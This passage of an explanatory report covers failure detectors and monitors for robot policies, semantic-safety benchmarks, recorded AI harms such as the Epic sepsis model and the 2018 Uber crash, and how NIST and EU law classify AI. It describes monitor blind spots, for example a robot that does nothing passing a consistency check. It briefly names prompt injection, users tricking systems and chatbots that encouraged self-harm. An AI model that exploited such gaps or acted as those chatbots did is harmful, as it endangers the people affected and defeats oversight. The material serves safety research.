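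The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the threshold comes only from successful runs. The guarantee is also weaker when the calibration set is small. The chair test used ten successful runs for calibration, so even a threshold at the highest score seen cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

Repeated sampling is also slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.45 seconds per step for a detector that samples 256 action sequences, against about 0.04 seconds for the paper's own method, FAIL-Detect. The best version of FAIL-Detect learns the distribution of observations in successful runs and raises an alarm when a new observation is improbable. This makes it a generative model in the statistical sense, but it does not use the policy's actions, so it could also monitor a regression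 policy.

With the best scoring method chosen for each test, FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. When the researchers crumpled the towel a robot had to fold, or used one of an unfamiliar colour, thresholds from the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones.

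Other detectors use the numbers computed inside the policy's network. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on these numbers from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond to each decision. It worked with policies that generate actions by flow matching and with others that output them as tokens, as language models do with text. On simulated tasks it wasn't trained on, its AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones averaged 78%, where chance is 50%. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, no detector in the comparison exceeded 64%. On three of five benchmarks, SAFE raised more false alarms than its conformal threshold was supposed to allow, probably because the new tasks differed from the calibration tasks.

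The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated sampling. It needs only one chunk per decision and adds 1% to 2% to the computing time. It raises an alarm if the network's internal numbers are far from those in the training data, or if successive chunks keep disagreeing. It calculates the internal numbers from a fixed noise sample, so that they change only when the observation does. Both checks could in principle work on a regression policy that returns overlapping chunks.

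The results below come from real robots, with thresholds intended to limit false alarms from each of the two checks to 5%.

| Task | Policy | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 52% | 0% |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 69% | 33% |

The researchers calibrated each threshold on only 20 runs, so one unusual run could shift it a lot. They warn that the detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and that people should not rely on it alone for safety.

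An alarm also has to come early enough. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used only successful runs to train a simple linear formula that estimates from π0.5's internal numbers how much of the task remains. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. If the formula estimates that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and a large enough lag triggers an alarm. On 600 simulated runs, the researchers compared the formula with two versions of SAFE and with Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The table shows the share of failures caught at each point in the run, with false alarms held to 5%.

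| Detector | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Some failures may not have begun by the halfway point, so even a perfect detector might not catch them all by then. By the end, every method still missed at least 23% of failures. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, it fails in about 50 of every 1,000 runs. The most sensitive detector in the table would catch about 39 of those failures and raise about 48 false alarms. More than half of its alarms would be false, and people might start to ignore them.

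These detectors also define failure as not completing the task. If a robot bumps someone's arm on the way to the sink but then puts the mug down correctly, the run counts as a success, so a detector trained on such labels may learn to treat the bump as normal.

### Common-sense limits

A distance filter would let a robot put a plastic bowl on a hot stove unless someone had specified that the two must stay apart. Researchers call such common-sense limits semantic safety, because they depend on what the objects are as well as where they are.

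*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how well AI models recognise such dangers. Each question describes a situation and gives an instruction, and some include a picture. A vision-language model judges whether the instruction is desirable, and the score is how often it agrees with people. The researchers test models with and without a constitution, a written list of rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. They also examine whether automatic amendments improve the rules and how specific the rules should be. Asimov's First Law forbids injuring people without mentioning particular hazards such as melted plastic. A rule against putting plastic on a stove is clearer but would not cover a paper towel.

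The judge works the same way whichever kind of policy controls the arm. A high score would show that the model recognises dangerous instructions, but not that a robot using it avoids danger. For example, "Put the bowl on the counter" is a harmless instruction, but the robot may still set the bowl on a burner next to the counter.

Engineers can address part of this problem by turning common-sense rules into barriers. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* cites a system by Selvaggio and colleagues that enforces semantic limits with control barrier functions, using a map of the scene made in advance. In the kitchen, a vision-language model could label the bowl as plastic and the burner as hot, and a filter could then keep them 15 cm apart using the same formula as before. Because the model is slow, it would run before the arm moves, while the faster filter would run throughout.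 If the model mislabelled the bowl as steel, the filter would let the arm put it on the burner.

### Checking a predicted future

Before the robot moves, some world action models generate a video of what should happen. A monitor can compare this video with what the camera then records, and a large difference suggests that the remaining planned actions no longer fit the situation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, trained a small network to make this comparison. It receives the predicted images, the latest real image, the remaining actions and the instruction, and estimates whether the robot should continue or replan. Each check takes 0.015 seconds, because the large model does not have to run again. Across 50 simulated tasks with varied scenes, robots with this check succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 87.4% for robots that carried out all 64 planned actions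 without checking, a difference that could be due to chance. On six tasks with a real robot, where movements are less exact, the check raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

A monitor that compared the pictures by pixel similarity achieved 85.1% on the same simulated tasks, which was worse than not checking. A shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the task, while a mug that has slipped 1 cm in the gripper changes very few.

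Detecting a problem is also easier than fixing it. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, built a monitor that distinguished failed from successful simulated runs with an AUC of 99.2%. When it raises an alarm, a vision-language model compares the predicted image with the real one and writes a short correction, such as "pick up the cup". The failure rate on the LIBERO benchmark fell only from 2.15% to 1.90%, so the system prevented about one failure in nine. On a harder version of the benchmark, it fell from 27.4% to 27.0%. Near a person, the alarm may be more useful than the correction, because stopping the robot is often enough.

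A monitor of this kind can also miss a robot that does nothing. According to *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), runs generally succeed more often when the predicted images and actions agree, but failed runs with little movement can also look consistent. If a policy predicts that the arm will stay still and then doesn't move it, the prediction and action agree. The diffusion policy that never left its resting position in Cowling's trials might pass such a check.

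A monitor can use this method even if the policy does not generate video itself. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which checks a policy's planned actions against a separately trained world model. Engineers could pair such a model with a regression policy, or with Fast-WAM, which skips video generation to save time. The separate model would add computing time, but it would be less likely to share the policy's mistakes.

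A robot can also do what was predicted and still hurt someone. If the predicted video shows the gripper pressing on a child's hand, and the gripper then does so, the prediction and the outcome match. To prevent the injury, a monitor would have to check the predicted video for harm before the arm moves. Like the guardrail in LeCun's planner, it would miss any contact that the world model failed to predict.

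## Harms recorded from systems in use

Some failures get past every test and safeguard, and people discover them only after they cause harm. Hospitals can compare a model's alarms with what happened to each patient, crash investigators can reconstruct an accident from the vehicle's data, and researchers collect news reports about chatbots, image generators and robots. Only the hospital records give a failure rate, because they also include cases in which nothing went wrong.

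### Decisions based on forecasts about people

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an 85-year-old American whose health insurer used a model that predicted she would need 17 days of care. After 17 days she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying. The wrong forecast would have done little harm if the insurer had used it only to plan ahead and had checked on her before it stopped paying.

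In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that use machine learning to predict someone's future and then make a decision about that person. They examined eight influential ones closely and described seven flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision changes the outcome | Setting a higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely |
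| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A tool for choosing patients for extra care predicted their healthcare costs, which are a poor guide to need when people have unequal access to care |
| The training data come from somewhere else | Some US courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detained too many people |
| Life outcomes are hard to predict | A widely used model for sepsis was much less accurate than its developer had reported |
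| Accuracy differs between groups | Oregon withdrew a tool for deciding which families to investigate, after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot contest the decision | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data |
| People adapt to the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which gave them less reason to protect their kidneys |

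The patients, doctors and others who helped to develop the kidney score noticed the problem in time, and its developers abandoned it.

Missing information explains part of the inaccuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants who are the same age and have the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal records. One is deeply remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third intends to commit the crime again. A model that sees only their age, past offences and relatives' records has to give all three the same score. Similarly, a robot's policy has to guess which drawer holds the cutlery if the camera doesn't show it.

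Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports on a talk in which Narayanan put the accuracy of criminal justice tools below 70% at best and compared them to a coin flip. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many defendants reoffend and how often judges are right. If 30% of defendants reoffend, a useless tool that always predicts "no" is right 70% of the time. But judges also make mistakes, so a tool with 68% accuracy could still improve on a judge who decides alone. High accuracy is also not enough to make a tool safe. Narayanan pointed out that facial recognition now works very well, which is part of why using it for mass surveillance is harmful.

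Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for their impact, so the cases show that these flaws occur in important systems but not how common they are among all predictive systems. Some of the flaws arise because the predictions are about people, who may change their behaviour to get a better score or have a right to appeal. These flaws do not apply to predictions about objects such as mugs or pumps. Robots do share the problems with unfamiliar surroundings, with actions that change the predicted outcome, and with using one thing as a stand-in for another. Behaviour cloning, for example, treats what the demonstrator did as a stand-in for what is safe.

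### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The table below is based on the paper's published totals.

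| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of patients and missed 67% of sepsis cases. About 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have missed about 82% of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

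Even a correct alarm is useful only if doctors learn something new from it. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one such patient for every 38 alarms.

Part of the disagreement with Epic concerns what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically useful. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, which suggests that the low accuracy was not peculiar to one hospital. Results differed greatly between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic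 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published AUCs for the model range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Even an engineer who knew exactly which model a hospital used, and not just that it was predictive, could not have said how well it would work there.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a simpler statistical formula, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The original model, which ran silently in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. One likely weakness of the original was its use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign,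 since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

The new version still raises many false alarms because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it had its highest AUC, about 18 in every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of these cases, the model flags about 11 of those 18 and about 40 patients without sepsis, so roughly four in five alarms are false. At the University of Michigan, the model could not help with 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became ill within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

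The alarms may have made the new model look better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both and so be counted as correct, a mild form of self-fulfilling forecast. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new model arrived, so the effect was probably small. The test is a good record of the model's errors, but it did not measure how many deaths those errors caused or how many the alarms from either version prevented. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the first version.

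### Misuse and mistakes in generated content

Research on generative AI relies on reported incidents because no one has a comparable list of the occasions on which people used an image generator without harm. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) took incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and manually removed those that did not involve generative AI, which left 499. Two researchers practised coding on a tenth of them, then coded the rest independently and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. The table lists the most common problems. An incident can appear in more than one row.

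| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone used the system maliciously | 198 |
| Developers collected or used data improperly | 86 |
| Someone used AI where others expected human work | 80 |
| The system presented false statements as facts | 56 |
| The output did not suit the context | 36 |
| The training data were biased or of poor quality | 25 |
| A user failed to check work that needed professional care | 23 |
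| A user tricked the system into misbehaving | 19 |
| A safety feature failed or caused a new problem | 13 |

Malicious use appears in 40% of the incidents, and much of it involves deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or speech. For example, criminals have used them to imitate company executives and steal money. Here the generator works as its user intends, so making it more accurate would not protect the victim. False statements mostly come from systems that produce text, and they often cause harm together with a human mistake. For instance, a model invents court cases, and a lawyer cites them in a brief without checking them.

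Most of the people harmed had not used the system themselves. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving many types of AI, in which most victims were using the system and most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI causes harm in different ways from traditional AI. This is the most direct comparison available, but some of the difference may come from how the two teams worked. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify their incidents, whereas Li and colleagues read theirs. The earlier study was also not limited to predictive systems.

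Li and colleagues also define generative AI as AI that produces text, images, audio or video. A robot's movements fall outside that definition, so an injury caused by a robot arm would not be among the 499 incidents. Their finding that misuse is the main problem therefore cannot be extended to generative robot policies.

A later collection includes both types of AI and shows how much the setting matters. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They describe three in detail:

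- At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a system that looks for weapons in camera images mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. Nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.
- In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which they then shared.
- In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a character. The researchers coded the main failure as over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design.

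The weapons detector is a predictive system that made an ordinary mistake. A person who looked at the picture could have stopped the alarm. That check would not have helped in Spain, where the students wanted the fake images, or with a chatbot whose individual messages may have seemed harmless. Across the collection, harm occurred more often alongside misuse, weak oversight and unsuitable settings than alongside defects in the model. Jiao and colleagues treat this finding as provisional because their coders often disagreed about what had gone wrong. Their agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and conclusions are usually considered firm only above 0.8.

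*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes wrongful death lawsuits alleging that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to users' mental health problems. These are one side's claims, and a lawsuit does not establish what the chatbot caused unless a court examines the conversations and the person's circumstances.

### The 2018 death in Tempe, second by second

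A self-driving car can act directly on a forecast. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its software did.

The car's sensors detected objects, and the software sorted each one into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using its recent positions and the usual goal of its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane. The "other" class had no usual goal, so the software predicted that these objects would stay where they were. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

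The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The table shows how the software interpreted the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane | – |
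| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 63 km/h, and braked after it.

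The changes of class mattered because the software in Tempe discarded the object's earlier positions each time. Suppose an object is 6 m from the car's lane and one second later is 4.5 m away. Those two positions show that it will reach the lane in another three seconds. The second position alone doesn't show whether the object is moving. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software relied on that class's usual goal and predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane, when she was crossing it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

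The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand. It needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been enough. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away and could no longer stop in time.

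Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a collision was unavoidable within the braking limits, the software also did not brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact. The operator was supposed to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB also found that Uber rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention.

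The car had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably optimistic, but they illustrate the value of a safeguard that does not depend on the main system's predictions.

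Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The path predictor was predictive AI by any definition based on use. But a generative model that sampled many possible paths could have failed in the same way if the software had not passed it the woman's earlier positions. The decisive fault was in how one part of the system passed information to another. Testing the path predictor on people with complete, correctly labelled histories would have missed that fault.

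Earlier crash records gave little warning either. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car did not hit a person in any of them. An investigation like the NTSB's can explain one death in detail, but it doesn't estimate how often similar cars would kill someone.

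### Reports about robots

The AI Incident Database (2026) summary of records added from February to April lists seven under physical autonomy, robotics and clinical devices, and nine under chatbots, companions and self-harm. The first group covers machines that act in the physical world: buses, vans, robotaxis, delivery robots and navigation systems for doctors. Its total does not separate machines that run a learned policy from those that follow fixed rules, or, among learned policies, regression from generative ones.

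A broader count has the same limitation. Paligo, which sells software for technical documentation, analyzed 1,406 incidents recorded up to March 2026, according to PPC Land. Software-only systems account for 49%, nearly twice the share of all physical systems combined. Where the database had no suitable label, Paligo assigned one by searching for keywords, so some incidents may be misclassified. The result is also weak evidence about whether robots are safer than software, since far more people use a chatbot every day than work beside a robot arm.

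A useful report on a robot injury would need the kind of detail the NTSB had in Tempe. Investigators would want the camera images, the action chunk the policy returned, and the commands that reached the motors after any safety filter or balance controller had changed them. They could reproduce a regression policy's action by feeding the saved images and joint readings back in, but for a generative policy they would also need the starting noise.

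### Why the counts cannot be compared

It is tempting to add up the incidents for each type of AI and call the type with fewer incidents safer. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such a count mixes three quantities, which multiply together:

reported incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The invented example below compares a popular chatbot with a home robot.

| | Chatbot | Home robot |
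|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000 million | 1 million |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 50 |
| Harms per year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share reported | 10% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 40 |

The chatbot has two and a half times as many reported incidents, although each use of the robot is 50 times as likely to cause harm. Someone who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the chatbot is more dangerous for a child to use.

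Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. If harms double while use triples, harm per use falls by a third. In OECD (2026) data, reported AI incidents have risen, but their share of all AI-related events the OECD detects has stayed about the same. This suggests that growing attention to AI explains part of the rise. But the stable share does not prove that harm per use is stable, because it is measured against events in the news rather than uses of AI systems.

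Reporting depends on who notices a harm and who has a reason to publish it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings for US investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2%. Before or after an incident, their filings usually mentioned the kind of risk involved if a system had malfunctioned or been attacked, but hardly ever if the harm was to society, such as damage to the news media. Harm from predictive AI is probably easier to overlook than harm from generative AI, because an applicant whom a screening model wrongly rejects may never find out that a model was involved, while a deepfake of a politician soon attracts journalists.

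Editors also influence the totals. Atherton (2026) describes 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July, and explains that some came from working through old news or systematically collecting incidents on one subject. The batch includes a cluster of incidents with automated vehicles. If someone spends a month looking for robotaxi crashes, the number of robotaxi records rises whether or not the cars have become more dangerous.

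One record can describe a single conversation, a safety test or a summary of many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2025 records included three safety tests and three summaries of many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the records represented 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of that increase came from the figure OpenAI had published.

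*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 events involving AI agents. A generative system took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those, or 24%, caused actual harm. The other 255 include demonstrations by researchers who wanted to expose a weakness before anyone exploited it. Adding another 336 harmless demonstrations to the collection would lower the share to 12% without making any agent safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 24% as a measure of the risk in use.

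Incident labels add further uncertainty. Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, told TIME that the AI Incident Database lumps together technologies as different as automated vehicles and chatbots, which makes trends hard to see. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the database has several classification schemes, none of which covers all its records. To fill this gap, MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents with a language model. In the version that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, 567 of 1,498 incidents fall under malicious actors and 314 under failures and limitations of AI systems. These categories describe the kind of risk, so a deepfake and a hacked classifier could both fall under malicious actors.

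Counting incidents also gives a death the same weight as a wrong answer about a film. Weighting incidents by severity would help if people agreed on the ratings. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but a ranking of predictive AI, generative AI and robots by total severity would depend heavily on who rated the incidents.

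## How standards and laws draw the line

Standards and laws classify AI systems before anything goes wrong, unlike incident databases. Their labels can determine which attacks an engineer prepares for, who inspects a product and when a company has to comply. Suppose a manufacturer sells two versions of the arm that clears a table. Both have the same camera, motors and gripper and follow written instructions, but one runs a regression policy and the other a generative policy. The label makes no difference if the same rules apply to both.

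### NIST's two lists of attacks

In NIST's 2025 catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. The table counts the entries in each list.

| Kind of attack | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making the system unavailable | 4 | 3 |
| Making it behave wrongly | 7 | 6 |
| Obtaining private information | 4 | 9 |
| Misusing its abilities | 0 | 1 |
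| Tampering through a supplier | 1 | 1 |

Some attacks appear in several rows because they can serve several purposes. Going by NIST's identification numbers, there are 23 different attacks, and only five are in both lists. One of the five is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

Evasion, which means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, appears only under predictive AI. Prompt injection, which means using text to make a model depart from its instructions, appears only under generative AI. Under predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made automated vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Their examples of generative AI taking action are language models that browse the web or run commands on a computer. An engineer studying how an attack could make a robot move dangerously would therefore find the best examples under predictive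 AI, even if the robot ran a generative policy.

Both versions of the arm take camera images and instructions as input, so both kinds of attack could matter for either one. A generative policy still depends on the camera image, and a regression policy built on a language model can still misread text. Vassilev and colleagues also note that attackers can alter the inputs of both classes of system, so their lists are better read as a guide to typical systems than as a strict boundary, and an engineer would need both lists for the arm.

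Misuse appears only under generative AI and covers attempts to get around the protections that developers add to prevent harmful uses. The category makes sense for a chatbot, which can do thousands of things, some of them harmful. A malicious user can do much less with a model that forecasts pump failures. But predictive systems can be misused too, as when a government uses facial recognition for mass surveillance. That case doesn't fit the category because the government controls the system and has no protection to get around.

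Like the chatbot, the arm can be misused because it accepts a wide range of instructions, and sampling has little to do with it. Someone could tell the arm to put a plastic bowl on a hot burner, and the regression version might carry out the instruction as readily as the generative one.

### Security controls for each class

NIST plans to turn these lists into practical guidance called overlays. An overlay is a selection of security controls from NIST's general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. In its January 2026 outline, NIST proposed separate volumes for predictive, generative and agentic AI, plus an overview volume and one for AI developers. To write an overlay, NIST matches each attack in the 2025 catalogue with controls that could prevent it, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the rest to the use case.

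The controls could therefore be divided in the same way as the two lists of attacks. If the manufacturer treated the arm as purely predictive, the matching overlay might not cover prompt injection. NIST says organisations can combine overlays, so the manufacturer could use the predictive, generative and agentic ones together. A wrong label would then do less harm, but the label would not have saved the manufacturer any work.

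Many of the controls proposed for predictive AI would suit either version of the arm. They include giving each user and program only the access it needs, checking inputs, filtering outputs, and having a procedure for failing safely.

None of NIST's use cases is specifically about robots. The two predictive ones are equipment maintenance and résumé screening, and the arm fits the agentic class better than either of the other classes. All the overlays concern security, so they could help stop an attacker from taking over the arm, but they are not meant to prevent its ordinary mistakes.

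NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, its project page still offered the January outline and listed no draft overlay. That same day, NIST renamed the project to match the government's switch to the term "super intelligence", but kept the proposed classes the same.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

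The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under this definition, credit scores and poems are both generated outputs. Both versions of the arm count as AI systems, regardless of whether a movement is a prediction or content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this definition unchanged.

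The Act's most demanding duties apply to high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system and allow for human oversight. According to the European Union, these requirements address problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, all of which can occur in both predictive and generative AI. NIST's résumé screener would be high-risk, and so would a language model that wrote a paragraph about each applicant and recommended whom to interview.

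EU law treats general-purpose models differently because developers release them before anyone has chosen a particular use. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists transparency and reporting among the duties of their developers, with further duties for the largest models. Most of these models are generative, but the duties depend on how many different tasks a model can do. A robot policy that only clears tables would probably not count as general-purpose, though the image and text model that engineers built it on might.

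The 2026 amendments delayed some of these duties and added a new ban. The dates below come from the regulation and from *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
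| Machine-readable marks on generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | New | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the rules for generated content apply, while employers that use AI to screen résumés have another year before the high-risk duties begin. Legislators postponed those duties because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, not because they consider generative AI more dangerous.

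### Where EU law does mention generative AI

The marking rule covers synthetic audio, images, video and text but not motion, so the generative version of the arm produces nothing that must be marked. It is less clear how the rule should apply to a world action model such as DreamZero, which generates a video of each movement along with the motor commands. The video may never leave the robot, and marking it would not protect anyone near the arm.

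The new ban also depends on what a system generates. It covers products designed to make such images. It also covers products that can foreseeably be used to make them, if the provider has not added reasonable safeguards. The app that students in Almendralejo used to make fake nude images of their classmates is an obvious example. The generated image is itself the harm, so it would be hard to write the rule without referring to generation.

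EU law also separates predictive and generative AI in its rules on who may inspect a system. Some high-risk products need approval from an independent assessor, and the 2026 regulation introduced codes for the technologies each assessor is qualified to examine. One group of codes covers machine learning "excluding generative AI and general-purpose AI systems" and includes separate codes for systems that process images, text and other data. Generative AI has its own code, and agentic AI falls under a code for emerging technologies.

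These codes could matter for a surgical robot, which is a medical device. Its assessor would probably need the code for image and video if the robot ran a regression policy that used camera images, and might need the code for generative AI if it ran a diffusion policy. The list of codes does not define "generative AI", so someone would have to decide whether a system that generates only motion counts. The robot's manufacturer would have the same high-risk duties in either case.

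Once the high-risk duties begin, a manufacturer can keep selling a robot model that was already on the market, provided its design does not change significantly. Replacing a regression policy with a generative one might count as a significant change, and so might the reverse.

### What machinery law requires

The table-clearing arm is a machine, so it falls under different rules from the surgical robot. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Van der Zwaan explains in *Technical perspective* that it replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) describes the regulation's treatment of autonomous robots and of systems with "self-evolving behaviour" as central new features.

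Until July 2026, manufacturers of some robots had to meet both the AI Act's high-risk duties and the Machinery Regulation. Amendments then removed most of this overlap by leaving machinery to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, headed *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. However, the new machinery rules could apply for about 18 months before the additional AI requirements do.

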